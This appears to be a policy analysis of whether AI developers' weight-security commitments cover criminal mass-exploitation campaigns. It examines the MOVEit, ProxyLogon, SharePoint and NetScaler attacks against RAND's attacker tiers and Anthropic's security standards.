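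In October 2024 Anthropic removed from its lower standard, ASL-2, a commitment to protect against "scaled attacks and distillation attacks". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The policy's change history doesn't define scaled attacks, and the only reason it gives for the removal concerns distillation. "Scaled attacks" may well refer to sending a model huge numbers of queries, so the phrase is weak evidence that Anthropic ever promised, or stopped promising, to withstand mass exploitation.

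### Wording that would settle the question

Developers that adopt RAND's levels inherit their ambiguity, and the effect depends on the level. The framework quoted earlier that recommends level 2 for certain weapons-related models covers untargeted attacks by capable groups, but doesn't require anyone to assume that those groups have zero-days. The case is clearer for developers that commit to security against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Their commitment includes a syndicate's mass campaigns unless they add an exception.

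Words such as "untargeted", "opportunistic" and "sophisticated" cause trouble because each can suggest several things at once. Readers may take "untargeted", for instance, to mean that the exploit is old or the attacker unskilled, and neither follows. A developer could avoid this by writing something like:

> We aim to protect model weights from any attacker without state backing, including one who enters through a zero-day in widely used software, whether or not they targeted us specifically.

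This puts the ShareDock gang in scope without anyone having to estimate its skill or its spending per victim. It also makes clear that the promise concerns weights. The developer would need a separate sentence about payroll files, customer data and research notes, and might reasonably promise less for those. For example, it could promise to limit how much sensitive material it keeps on any internet-facing server.

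A developer would need to address state campaigns in a separate sentence. A developer that can't promise to withstand a state's full effort against it might still promise to withstand a state campaign that targets everyone, at least until the attackers single it out. Such a commitment would fill the gap in Anthropic's 2025 lists.

RAND could make a similar repair by stating that a campaign's tier depends on the strongest capability any one victim faces, regardless of how many others face it. Developers at SL2 would then know that their level doesn't cover zero-days. The drawback is that some cheap attacks would move up a tier. If a lone professional spent OC2's whole budget on a $10,000 zero-day, the attack would count as OC3, and some developers would have to pay for a higher security level to defend against it.

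## The MOVEit campaign of 2023: criminals with their own zero-day

The ShareDock gang is invented, but Cl0p did much the same thing to users of a real product, MOVEit Transfer, in May 2023. That summer Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, suggested that Cl0p might have skills and funding that only state-backed hackers could match. If so, a developer that prepares for criminals but not for states may be underestimating criminals. The record of the campaign supports part of Talos's suggestion.

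### What MOVEit servers held

Organizations use MOVEit Transfer, made by the US company Progress Software, to exchange confidential files with outsiders. An employer might send salary records to its payroll provider, or a pension fund might send its list of members to a research firm. Thousands of governments, financial institutions and other bodies use it, according to *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a running count of victims by the security company Emsisoft.

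The servers were well suited to data-theft extortion because each one collected sensitive files from across an organization, and most had to accept requests from the internet. A thief who got in could steal something valuable without exploring the rest of the network.

Only about 2,500 of these servers were reachable from the internet on 31 May 2023, most of them apparently in the US, according to the security company Rapid7 (2023). SecurityScorecard, another security company, traced 2,500 vulnerable servers to 790 organizations, including 200 government agencies (Bajak, 2023, *Energy Department was one of the U.S. federal agencies breached*). It may have missed some organizations, but the number that Cl0p could attack directly was probably in the hundreds or low thousands.

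### A holiday weekend

The mass theft began on Saturday 27 May 2023, at the start of the Memorial Day weekend in the US. SecurityWeek reported that in some cases the attackers were stealing data within minutes of installing their web shell. Progress warned its customers on 30 May and released a patch the next day, according to Insurance Journal (2023), so for about four days no customer could have patched. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, said that many organizations installed the patch before attackers exploited their servers. The patch came too late for those that had lost files over the weekend, and Burton and Wyre (2023), who kept a timeline for Rapid7, recorded more break-ins on 1 June.

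Some researchers put the start earlier. Bajak reports that an analyst at SecurityScorecard said the hackers were already breaking in and stealing data by 29 March. Duo's *UNC4857 Exploits MOVEit Transfer Flaw in Data Extortion Attacks* says that another company saw someone scanning for MOVEit's login page on 3 March, but a scan doesn't prove that anyone broke in. Rapid7 and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, dated the earliest attacks they had confirmed to 27 or 28 May. A few earlier thefts are possible, but a large wave would probably have left traces in many victims' logs.

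By 5 June Cl0p had claimed responsibility, and Microsoft had attributed the attacks to a Cl0p affiliate it calls Lace Tempest. Other companies track overlapping sets of hackers as FIN11 or TA505. Mandiant at first gave the attackers a new label, saying it had too little evidence to link them to FIN11, but it merged the two later that month, as its *Rapid Response Case Study* (2023) notes. Cl0p later leaked the stolen data as well, so there is little doubt about who was responsible.

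On 6 June the gang posted a notice on its leak site telling victims to contact it by 14 June to negotiate. After GoAnywhere it had sent ransom notes to executives at the companies it stole from, so asking victims to write first probably saved a lot of work. According to ReliaQuest, another security company, the gang began naming victims on 14 June, had named 89 by the end of the month, and later named nearly 250. The gang also claimed to have deleted everything it took from governments, cities and police forces. Emsisoft treats the gang's listing of the British and Irish communications regulators on 17 July as proof that this claim was false.

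### How the attack worked

The flaw, CVE-2023-34362, allows SQL injection. Many web applications keep their records in a database and request them in a language called SQL. Suppose ShareDock has a box where customers type a claim number, and the program pastes the typed text into a request such as "find the claim with this number". If an attacker types a number followed by an instruction, the database carries out the instruction too, because nothing marks which words came from the program and which from the visitor. Programmers can prevent this by sending the typed text separately from the request, so that the database never treats it as an instruction. Security researchers have written about the problem since the late 1990s.

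Attackers started with the SQL injection and combined it with a deserialization flaw to run their own code on the server, according to Rapid7's annual study of attacks, the *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (Condon, Fewer and Beek, 2024). Programs often pack data into a compact form and later unpack, or deserialize, it. A program that unpacks a stranger's data without checking it may run the stranger's code. The attack didn't require a password, and the SQL injection flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

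The attackers then installed a web shell, which Mandiant named LEMURLOOT. According to CISA, its filename closely resembled that of a genuine MOVEit page, and it responded only to requests that carried the right password. It could download files and create an administrator account called "Health Check Service". That account was stored in the database, so the attackers could still get back in if a victim rebuilt the web server but kept the old database.

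Mandiant's *MOVEit Transfer* (2023), a guide for victims, says that LEMURLOOT also returned a list of every file, with its size and the uploader's name, and a list of the organizations set up on the server. If the server kept its files in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the web shell copied the access keys as well. An attacker might be able to use those keys to take files directly from the cloud, although Mandiant's early analysis didn't establish how widely this happened.

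*MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method*, by the breach-investigation firm Kroll, calls the first wave of attacks "largely automated" and examines a script that Cl0p used to copy files. Kroll found traces of the web shell's own download function in about 5% of its cases. Cl0p more often used another method, so a victim that looked for traces of only one method could have missed the theft.

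### How many organizations, and how many of them ran MOVEit

Emsisoft compiled its count from breach notifications, company filings and Cl0p's leak site. News outlets reported the count as it grew, including SecurityWeek in *MOVEit Hack* and *Nearly 1,000 Organizations, 60 Million Individuals Impacted by MOVEit Hack*, and TechTarget in *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations*. Cybersecurity Dive combined Emsisoft's count with data from KonBriefing Research, a German firm that kept its own count.

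| Date of count | Organizations | People | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 347 | more than 18 million | SecurityWeek |
| 6 August 2023 | 597 | 39.7 million | Insurance Journal |
| 24 August 2023 | 988 | about 59.2 million | SecurityWeek |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,095 | 62.1 million | TechTarget |
| 1 January 2024 | more than 2,700 | 93.3 million | Cybersecurity Dive |
| 28 June 2024 | 2,773 | 95.8 million | Emsisoft |

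Reports of the campaign give very different totals, largely because they quote the count at different dates. CISA's advisory estimates that TA505 had broken into more than 8,000 organizations worldwide, but this much larger number covers all of the group's attacks, not only the MOVEit campaign.

Between 24 August and the autumn count, the number of affected organizations more than doubled, but the number of people rose by only about 5%. Many of the newly counted organizations were probably small, or had lost data about people already in the total. Emsisoft warns it can't remove such overlaps, so the number of different people affected must be below 95.8 million. Two companies, Maximus and Welltok, account for more than a fifth of the total.

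Most of these organizations never ran the software that Cl0p attacked. Cybersecurity Dive calculated that 84% of known victims lost data through an outside supplier. If that share holds for all 2,700 organizations, Cl0p broke into about 430 of them and took the data of the other 2,270 or so from suppliers' servers. Emsisoft's statement that data left "hundreds of MOVEit deployments" is consistent with this estimate.

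Emsisoft describes organizations exposed through long supply chains, in which a vendor used a contractor, which used a subcontractor, which used MOVEit. Some organizations were exposed through several vendors at once. A US college, for example, could lose data through a national student-records service, a pension provider and a health insurer. Education accounts for 39.1% of the known victims, more than any other sector.

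So the headline figure overstates how many organizations the attackers got into. Cl0p broke into perhaps twice as many organizations as the SolarWinds attackers singled out for closer attention, but its intrusions were far shallower.

The supplier figures also complicate the argument that tiers fail, which assumed that a developer must run the product to be exposed. A developer that had never installed MOVEit could still have lost its payroll records if its payroll provider used it. Such a theft gives the attackers files about the developer but no foothold in its network, so it threatens the weights much less.

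All of these figures leave out victims who kept quiet. Nathan Little, whose firm handled dozens of MOVEit cases, estimated that the breach had probably affected thousands of companies and said the exact number might never be known, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. Disclosure rules vary by US state, and a company that paid promptly might never have appeared on the leak site. Cl0p could have broken into some of the missing victims directly, in which case the true share of direct victims would be higher than 16%.

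### Few victims paid

In July 2023, Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) estimated that Cl0p would probably earn $75 million to $100 million from the campaign. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, expected the money to come from "just a small handful of victims". Very few victims had tried to negotiate, but those that paid had paid several times the average ransom, which was $740,144 that quarter across all extortion cases in Coveware's data.

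Judging by these figures, the gang probably needed few payments. If "several times" means five, each payment was about $3.7 million, and 20 to 27 payments would bring in $75 million to $100 million. Coveware thought the campaign might directly affect more than 1,000 companies, in which case fewer than 3% of them would have paid.

Victims had good reasons to refuse to pay. A company that can't use its computers may pay to get back to work, but one whose files have only been copied gets nothing except a promise that the thieves won't publish them. Coveware considers the benefit of that promise minimal at best. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future knew of at least three cases where stolen data appeared online six to ten months after the victim paid, according to Bajak. Cl0p seems to have responded by demanding much more from each victim, in the hope that a few would agree.

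The income estimate is rough because Coveware made it while negotiations were still going on and victims rarely disclose payments. TechTarget found that security experts disagreed about how lucrative the campaign had been. Still, even a tenth of the lower figure would be $7.5 million, more than seven times RAND's maximum budget for an OC3 operation. The full $75 million would pay for seven operations at OC4's maximum budget. Whatever the gang's budget was before this campaign, that much money could pay for more exploits and more people for the next one.

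Victims are harmed whether or not they pay. Emsisoft multiplied the number of people affected by IBM's average data breach cost of $165 per record and got $15.8 billion. It offers this figure only as an illustration, because nobody can calculate the real cost accurately and the average may not apply to breaches this large. But even one hundredth of that would exceed what Coveware expected Cl0p to earn.

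### Two years of preparation

The best evidence for Cisco Talos's suggestion comes from Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023). Kroll went back through its clients' server logs and found activity resembling the 2023 attack on several earlier dates:

- 6 to 18 July 2021, at a pace that suggested someone was typing the commands by hand
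- 27 April 2022, for about two hours, when an automated tool went through two clients' servers in less than 24 seconds
- 15 to 16 May 2023, for about 20 hours
- 22 May 2023, for less than 22 minutes

Each time, the requests fetched information that identified the organization running the server. Kroll concluded with "high confidence" that the exploit was available and in use by July 2021. If so, Cl0p had it throughout the GoAnywhere campaign in early 2023 and kept it in reserve.

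Kroll has decent evidence that these visitors were Cl0p. Other investigators had already linked the internet address used in July 2021 to Cl0p's attempts on a different file-transfer product that month. The addresses used in 2022 and on 15 to 16 May 2023 came from the same range as several used in the GoAnywhere campaign.

Cl0p's capabilities in 2021 are less certain. Fetching an identification number shows that the attackers could get some information out of the server, but not that they could already install a web shell and take every file. Condon and colleagues, writing the following year, said only that the campaign "may have been" the result of nearly two years of reconnaissance and testing. In Urgent Communications' *Cl0P gang sat on exploit for MOVEit flaw for nearly two years*, Scott Downie of Kroll compared the early visits to "turning the doorknob, seeing it turn, then walking away".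 He added that the gang might also have been identifying potential targets.

If Kroll is right, Cl0p was unusually patient, since anyone else who found the flaw in those two years could have reported it and made the exploit nearly worthless. But Cl0p may have waited for ordinary business reasons. A gang can negotiate with only so many victims at a time, and an exploit loses much of its value soon after its first large-scale use, so using GoAnywhere first and MOVEit second would get the most out of both. Attacking on a holiday weekend, when fewer staff would be watching, also suggests planning, but choosing that date took no special skill.

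The test visits also make it less clear that the campaign was untargeted. Cl0p seems to have attacked every MOVEit server it could, but it may already have had a list of their owners by 27 May. A gang with such a list could notice a well-known AI developer before the theft began, rather than weeks later while sorting through files.

### An old kind of flaw

Finding a flaw like this one doesn't normally take a state's resources. Most of the flaws behind recent mass attacks have had simpler causes than memory corruption, in which a program writes data to the wrong part of its memory. Memory corruption is usually harder to exploit, though Condon and colleagues note that skilled attackers still like it.

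The security company Huntress found more flaws in MOVEit during a code review, and Progress patched them on 9 June. By 6 July Progress had disclosed five flaws or groups of flaws beyond the original one, including another critical SQL injection that didn't require a login. This suggests that a competent team examining the code in 2021 had a fair chance of finding a flaw. The later researchers had an advantage, though, because they knew what kind of mistake the programmers had made and had a strong reason to look for more.

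Other specialists reproduced the attack fairly quickly. Huntress published a video on 6 June that appeared to show it working, and Rapid7 released a complete exploit on 12 June. They too had an easier job than Cl0p, because the patch showed where the flaw was. Akamai says its web traffic filter protected customers from attempts to exploit the flaw. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is plausible because such filters are designed to detect familiar kinds of attack, and SQL injection is among the most familiar.

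Someone outside Cl0p may have found the flaw. Duo reported that Mandiant had seen people associated with the gang looking for partners to work on SQL injections. If one of those partners supplied the exploit, the campaign is better evidence of what criminals can hire or buy than of Cl0p's own skill. The distinction matters little to a developer, since the exploit works equally well either way.

The flaw's simplicity isn't strong evidence against state-level skill, either. Also in May 2023, the maker of Barracuda email gateways disclosed that an attacker had used a zero-day to break into many of its devices. Investigators suspect a Chinese espionage group. That flaw was a command injection, which is also a simple and well-known kind. But the intruders' backdoor was so persistent that the maker eventually told customers to stop using the affected devices, Condon and colleagues report. The two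 campaigns exploited similar kinds of flaw but differed in what the attackers did after getting in.

### Loud, quick and shallow

Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, made the same comparison with SolarWinds on 15 June 2023. She said that the intruders were not using MOVEit to gain wider access, stay in victims' systems or steal particular high-value information, and she called the attack "largely an opportunistic one". The Record reported that, as far as the US government knew, the gang took only files that were on the server when it broke in.

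Easterly was speaking less than three weeks after the attack began and relying on discussions with companies, so she might have missed some deeper intrusions. But her description fits the timing. Condon and colleagues saw attackers enter and leave file-transfer servers within minutes or hours. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024), an annual review of its investigations, says that the company's own testers typically need five to seven days to reach their objectives inside a client's network. Cl0p had hundreds of victims and about four days before Progress released a patch, so it could have explored a few of their networks but hardly all of them.

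The campaign was also easy to notice. The attackers took large volumes of files and left web shells on many servers, and Progress discovered the flaw within days. By contrast, Google Cloud describes suspected Chinese hackers who went undetected in their victims' systems for an average of 393 days. Mandiant's investigators also encountered the MOVEit flaw more often than any other in 2023, and a spy agency would probably regard that much exposure as a failure.

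An extortion gang, however, has to reveal itself to get paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation on the Rise as Attackers Ditch Phishing*, which summarizes Mandiant's findings, explains that spies value zero-days partly for long-term access, while FIN11 targets file-transfer products because they offer large amounts of sensitive data quickly. Cl0p had little to gain from staying hidden after 27 May. Its test visits between July 2021 and May 2023, when secrecy was still useful, apparently went unnoticed.

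Going deeper into victims' networks would also have taken more effort. Coveware ranks extortion methods by effort and places encryption above simple data theft, because encryption requires attackers to control important machines across the victim's network. Cl0p had done this in earlier years but chose not to in the MOVEit campaign. The campaign therefore shows only that Cl0p could make money without moving through a network, not that it was unable to do so.

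### How close Cl0p came to a state

Cl0p had its own zero-day in a popular product and used it against hundreds of organizations within days, something people might once have expected only of a government. It doesn't seem to have needed a government's help. A senior CISA official told reporters that US officials had "no evidence to suggest coordination" between the gang and the Russian government.

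RAND's scale also takes account of an operation's resources. The placements below are interpretations of the public evidence.

| Resource | What the MOVEit campaign suggests | Tier that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nearly two years from the first suspected test, but perhaps only months of actual work | OC3, possibly OC4 |
| Money | Cost unknown; probable income far above OC4's budget | OC3, with the means for OC4 next time |
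| Staff | Number unknown; nothing clearly required more than ten people | OC3 |
| Expertise | Simple kinds of flaw, a web shell written for the product, little effort to hide after the theft | OC3 |
| Infrastructure | Internet addresses from the same range in more than one campaign, which helped investigators connect them | OC3 |
| Prior access | No known access to victims except through the exploit | OC3 or below |

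The campaign looks like the work of a very good OC3 group. It went well beyond OC2, a single professional with $10,000, even though Cl0p spent little effort on most of its victims. Nothing publicly known about the campaign required the hundred people or the intelligence-agency support of an OC4 operation. Cisco Talos was right that Cl0p's repeated use of zero-days was highly unusual for a ransomware gang, but went too far in suggesting that only state-backed groups could match the gang's skill and funding. A developer that wants to withstand criminals needs to plan for a zero-day in its ordinary business software, but the MOVEit campaign is no reason to expect criminals to behave like an intelligence service once they are inside.

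More evidence could change that judgement. The gang's internal messages, or testimony from a member, might show who found the flaw and what it cost. A discovery by two or three people in a few weeks would fit OC3 easily, while a purchase for several million dollars would exceed OC3's budget. The US has offered up to $10 million for information about Cl0p, so testimony may yet appear. A copy of the tool Cl0p used in 2021 would show whether the gang already had a complete exploit or only part of one.

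Records from victims' cloud accounts could test the claim that access was shallow. If Cl0p used the stolen Azure keys at many organizations to reach files that had never passed through MOVEit, it went further than CISA believed in June 2023. Determining whether the gang gave copies of the files to an intelligence service would require evidence from the gang or the government concerned, because victims' logs can't show it.

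## ProxyLogon in 2021: criminals using a flaw that states exploited first

Unlike Cl0p, which had its own zero-day for MOVEit, the criminals who attacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers in March 2021 used flaws that spies had already been exploiting for two months. Microsoft had also just published a patch, which anyone could study to find the flaws. The highest estimates put the number of hacked servers in the hundreds of thousands, but the number traced to criminals is much smaller.

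### What the Exchange flaws gave an attacker

Microsoft patched four flaws, but an attacker needed only two of them to take over a server. The Taiwanese security company DEVCORE found both in December 2020. The first made Exchange treat a stranger's request as coming from the server itself, so the stranger could act as an administrator. The second let an administrator save a file anywhere on the server. By combining them, an attacker with no password could save a web shell and use it to run any command on any Exchange server that accepted web traffic from the internet.

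ProxyLogon is DEVCORE's name for the first flaw, though people often use it for the whole set. The flaws were logic errors, not memory corruption bugs, which is why DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021) calls the exploit reliable and easy for attackers to reproduce.

A mail server is in some ways more valuable to an attacker than a file-transfer server. The first attackers exported whole mailboxes and downloaded the address book, according to Microsoft (2021). As Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) explains, many organizations also ran backup software on their Exchange servers under accounts with administrator rights over the entire network. An attacker could steal the passwords to those accounts and use them long after the owner had patched the server. The flaws didn't affect Exchange Online, the version Microsoft runs for its customers.

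### From quiet spying to a mass attack

*Operation Exchange Marauder*, a report by the security company Volexity (Grunzweig, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), dates the earliest known attack to 3 January 2021. DEVCORE sent Microsoft its findings, with a working exploit, on 5 January, so someone was already using at least the first flaw two days before Microsoft heard of it.

The Danish company Dubex also warned Microsoft on 27 January that attackers had hit its clients, and Volexity reported attacks on 2 February, according to a timeline by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021). Microsoft planned to release the patch on 9 March but brought it forward to 2 March. It described the attacks it had seen as "limited and targeted" and attributed them to Hafnium, its name for a state-sponsored group operating from China. Hafnium's usual targets included law firms, defence contractors and infectious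 disease researchers.

By then the attacks were no longer limited. KrebsOnSecurity says they turned into a worldwide scan on 26 and 27 February, and attackers rapidly installed web shells on the servers they found. Rapid7's *Mass Exploitation of Exchange Server Zero-Day CVEs* (2021) also reports more attacks from 27 February.

At least five espionage groups, including Hafnium, used the flaws while they were still zero-days. *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a group called Tick breaking into an IT company's server on 28 February. LuckyMouse and Calypso attacked government mail servers the next day, and the Winnti Group broke into two companies a few hours before the patch came out.

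The patch made the attacks more frequent, at least at first. By 3 March attackers had broken into tens of thousands of servers and were breaking into thousands more every hour, according to KrebsOnSecurity. ESET eventually identified more than ten groups exploiting the flaw, and all but one of those it could characterize were interested in espionage. One set of attackers it couldn't identify went after about 650 servers in three days but installed further tools on only a few of them, as the SolarWinds attackers had done with their targets.

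| Period in 2021 | Who was active | What they did | Scale on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January to 25 February | Hafnium, possibly others | Stole mail from chosen organizations | Unknown, apparently small |
| 26 February to 2 March | Hafnium, at least four other espionage groups, unidentified attackers | Scanned the internet and installed web shells before there was a patch | Unknown, probably thousands of servers |
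| 3 to 4 March | More espionage groups, unidentified attackers | Hurried to get into servers before their owners patched | Tens of thousands of servers by 3 March |
| From 5 March | Criminals, alongside the spies | Mined cryptocurrency and deployed ransomware | Six early DearCry victims; about 1,500 systems with Pydomer web shells |

### When the criminals arrived

The one exception on ESET's list was DLTMiner, a group linked to an earlier campaign that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. ESET first saw it on 5 March. Microsoft also noticed cryptocurrency miners within days of the patch. Some of their operators had previously attacked SharePoint, another Microsoft product, and seem to have added Exchange to their targets.

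A little later, by 9 March, attackers had begun using a new kind of ransomware called DearCry, according to The Record's *Microsoft Exchange servers targeted by DearCry ransomware abusing ProxyLogon bugs* (2021). Investigators learned of the attacks because victims uploaded their ransom notes to a website that identifies ransomware, and at first they knew of only six victims.

In *DearCry ransomware attacks exploit Exchange server vulnerabilities*, Loman (2021) examined two samples of DearCry for the security company Sophos and found that the program did almost nothing to hide from antivirus software. He concluded that it was either a beginner's work or an early prototype. It could still do serious damage because it overwrote the original files to prevent recovery. Microsoft, which calls the same program DoejoCrypt, saw cases in which attackers deployed the ransomware less than half an hour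 after running their first script.

Pydomer, an established ransomware gang, began exploiting the flaw even later. It broke into many of its victims between 18 and 20 March and left web shells on around 1,500 systems, but didn't deploy ransomware on all of them. On some, it left a ransom note but encrypted nothing. Microsoft couldn't tell whether this was deliberate extortion over stolen data or a failed attempt at encryption.

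These gangs were competing for a shrinking number of vulnerable servers. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) reports nearly 400,000 Exchange servers on 1 March, of which slightly more than 100,000 were still vulnerable on 9 March and about 82,000 on 12 March. By 25 March owners had patched or otherwise protected more than 92%, leaving at most about 32,000 vulnerable.

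That is much faster than the six months or more that Allodi and colleagues cite, but patching slowed after the first week, whereas their model assumes a steady rate. If owners had kept up the first week's pace, only about 55,000 servers would have remained vulnerable on 12 March. The careful owners patched quickly, so the criminals who arrived later found mostly servers whose owners were slow to patch. Some owners never caught up. Trend Micro reported in 2026 that a group aligned with China was still getting into organizations through Exchange flaws whose patches were years old.

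### How much of the reach was criminal

Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. KrebsOnSecurity reported on 5 March that at least 30,000 organizations in the US, and hundreds of thousands worldwide, had backdoors on their servers. ESET had detected web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries by 10 March, but it could see only servers that ran its products.

The worldwide estimate looks high. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, or half the Exchange servers in Microsoft's figures. Huntress' *Rapid Response*, a blog that the security company updated during the attacks, reports more than 350 web shells across roughly 3,000 vulnerable servers. Even if each web shell was on a different server, that is about 12% of them, and the same share worldwide would be around 47,000 servers. The true total could well be higher, because Huntress expected its number to rise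 and its customers may not be typical, but it would have to be more than four times as high to reach 200,000.

Whatever the total, criminals can't account for many of the early compromises. ESET first saw DLTMiner only about 18 hours before KrebsOnSecurity published its estimate of 30,000 US victims. Some of the unidentified attackers before then may have been criminals, but every group ESET identified from that period was seeking secrets.

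The FBI attributes more than 12,700 of the US victims to Hafnium, according to the US Justice Department's April 2026 press release *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. That would be about 42% of the 30,000, if the two figures count the same thing. Other spies presumably compromised some of the rest.

The largest specific figure for criminal activity is Pydomer's 1,500 systems. Microsoft says Lemon Duck, a botnet that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, broke into "numerous" servers, but gives no number. As late as 25 March, Microsoft called the amount of ransomware "extremely small". These figures understate the harm the criminals could do, because the DearCry attackers had run their password-stealing script on many more systems than they encrypted, and could have come back later or sold the passwords.

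A reasonable guess is that criminals got into several thousand servers in the first month, and spies into several times as many. If so, ProxyLogon is a poor example of criminals achieving a state's reach by themselves. MOVEit is a much better example, even though it involved fewer break-ins. ProxyLogon shows how easily criminals can follow a state once its exploit is no longer secret.

### How criminals inherit an exploit

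The vendor's announcement is the first thing that helps criminals. It names the product, describes roughly what the flaw allows, and warns that attackers are already using it, so criminals know that building an exploit will probably be worth the effort.

The patch then shows where the flaw is. Suppose the maker of ShareDock, the invented file server, publishes a new version whose login page rejects one kind of input that the old version accepted. Anyone can compare the two versions, find the changed lines and work out what the old version did wrong. Specialists call this reverse-engineering a patch, and it is far easier than searching the whole program for a flaw. Microsoft observes that attackers do it quickly, and AI is making it quicker.

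Someone may also publish a finished exploit. Around 10 March, a researcher posted one for Exchange on GitHub that combined two of the flaws (Paganini, 2021, *Expert publishes PoC exploit code for Microsoft Exchange flaws*). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it, which annoyed security staff who wanted to test their own networks. The first version needed some repairs, but another soon appeared that needed only minor changes, and the researcher who tested it warned that less skilled attackers could use it (ReliaQuest, *Microsoft Exchange Server exploit*).

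DLTMiner and DearCry were both active before exploit code became public on 10 March, so the criminals behind them must have got in some other way. The public code probably made later attacks easier.

They may have used web shells that other attackers had left behind. ESET noticed that DLTMiner appeared on servers that others had already attacked and that the web shells on those servers had nothing in common, so it suspected that DLTMiner's operators were hijacking them. If so, they didn't need an exploit. Gangs can also buy access from a broker, which Microsoft says ransomware attackers often do.

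So many attackers had broken into the same machines that some began to remove the others. On one server, Lemon Duck's operators found the DearCry attackers' script and a web shell. They removed their rivals' tools, then used a legitimate clean-up script to close the first Exchange flaw so that nobody else could get in. An administrator who scanned that server afterwards might have concluded it was safe.

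### Did the exploit leak before the patch?

ESET saw several groups using the exploit before 2 March, so they can't have learned it from the patch. It is unclear how anyone had it on 3 January, or how so many groups had it by the end of February.

DEVCORE confirmed on 4 March that the exploit in use was the same one it had sent to Microsoft. Loman adds that the attackers' web shells used the password "orange", which DEVCORE's researcher, who calls himself Orange Tsai, had written into his own exploit. ESET allows that two teams might have found the first flaw independently, but that is unlikely to explain the shared password.

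If those traces date from the first days of January, someone probably copied the exploit from DEVCORE before Microsoft received it. DEVCORE investigated itself and says it found no cause for concern. If the traces date only from late February, a leak from Microsoft or one of its partners would explain them, and the January attackers might have had their own exploit.

The activity in late February raised suspicion of a leak from a Microsoft programme that gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Microsoft sent attack code to about 80 of these partners on 23 February and that tools from the later attacks resembled it. The worldwide scan began on 26 February, three days after Microsoft sent the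 code. Gizmodo, citing the same newspaper, says that only some of the partners received the code and that about ten of the 80 or so companies were based in China.

Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* relays a slightly different account, from Bloomberg, in which partners may have tipped off hackers around 18 February and Microsoft looked into at least two Chinese companies. Either date is consistent with a leak. Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, but that doesn't rule out a partner. The timing makes a leak fairly plausible, though it would look the same if Hafnium had only heard that a patch was coming and decided to use its exploit as widely as possible while it still worked.

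### The FBI's clean-up and the charges

Hundreds of web shells were still on US servers at the end of March. In April, the US Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had obtained a court's permission to remove one early group's web shells. Agents sent each one a command that made the server delete the shell.

The FBI didn't patch the servers during the operation or look for anything else the intruders might have left. It also had to tell many of the owners afterwards, sometimes through their internet providers, because it had no contact details for them.

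In July 2021 the US and its allies attributed the Hafnium campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. US prosecutors have since charged two men, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the US in April 2026 to face nine counts. Zhang is still free, and in October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for information on where he is (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker*). The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

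If the allegations are true, state and criminal hacking are less distinct than the phases above suggest. Prosecutors say that Xu worked for a private company and reported to intelligence officers. He and others allegedly searched a law firm's mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources". But the Justice Department also describes a wider network of Chinese contractors who look for vulnerable computers everywhere, hope to find something the government will buy, and sell the rest to others. Apart from selling to a government, these contractors behave much like a criminal gang running a mass campaign.

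Such a contractor might take files from an AI company without having planned to. The worldwide scan of late February 2021 also seems to be a real example of the attack that was on neither of the two lists in Anthropic's 2025 standard.

### SharePoint in 2025 and NetScaler in 2026

Something similar happened in July 2025 to SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. Microsoft patched two flaws on 8 July, but the patches were incomplete and attackers found ways around them. Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to Storm-2603, a group it believed was based in China. Storm-2603 used the flaws to deploy ransomware from 18 July. Microsoft began releasing complete fixes on 20 July.

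In the SharePoint case, ransomware arrived two days before a working patch, whereas in the Exchange case it arrived about a week after one. It is uncertain whether Storm-2603 should count as criminal, since Microsoft couldn't say what its aims were. Its victims faced ransomware either way, and the first of them could not have avoided it by patching faster. Some attackers also stole cryptographic keys from the servers, which let them return after the owner had installed the fix.

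The NetScaler attacks of September 2026 resembled ProxyLogon, except that they involved two different flaws. NetScaler is a family of Citrix devices that stand between the internet and an organization's internal applications, and many organizations use them for remote access. News reports described suspected state hackers exploiting one flaw as a zero-day for weeks, followed by mass attacks on the other once the details were public.

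| | CVE-2026-88772 | CVE-2026-88771 |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices it works on | Only those with an optional encryption setting (DTLS) turned on | Any device with the default settings |
| Use before the patch | Since at least early September, by suspected state-sponsored hackers | At least one attempt on 24 September, by an unidentified attacker |
| Known victims | Dozens of organizations in North America and Europe | Number unknown |
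| Use after disclosure | Not part of the reported mass wave | Mass attacks by 29 September |

The two NetScaler flaws are easy to confuse because Citrix confirmed attacks on both on the same day, 27 September. Mandiant's remark about suspected state hackers applied to CVE-2026-88772 (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)*). The mass attacks used CVE-2026-88771, according to Zorz (2026) in *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)*.

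The choice makes sense for a mass attacker, who wants a flaw that works on every device without needing an unusual setting. A researcher at watchTowr had also published an exploit for the chosen flaw. Xavier Bellekens of the security company Lupovis said its sensors recorded attempts to use the flaw within minutes of publication.

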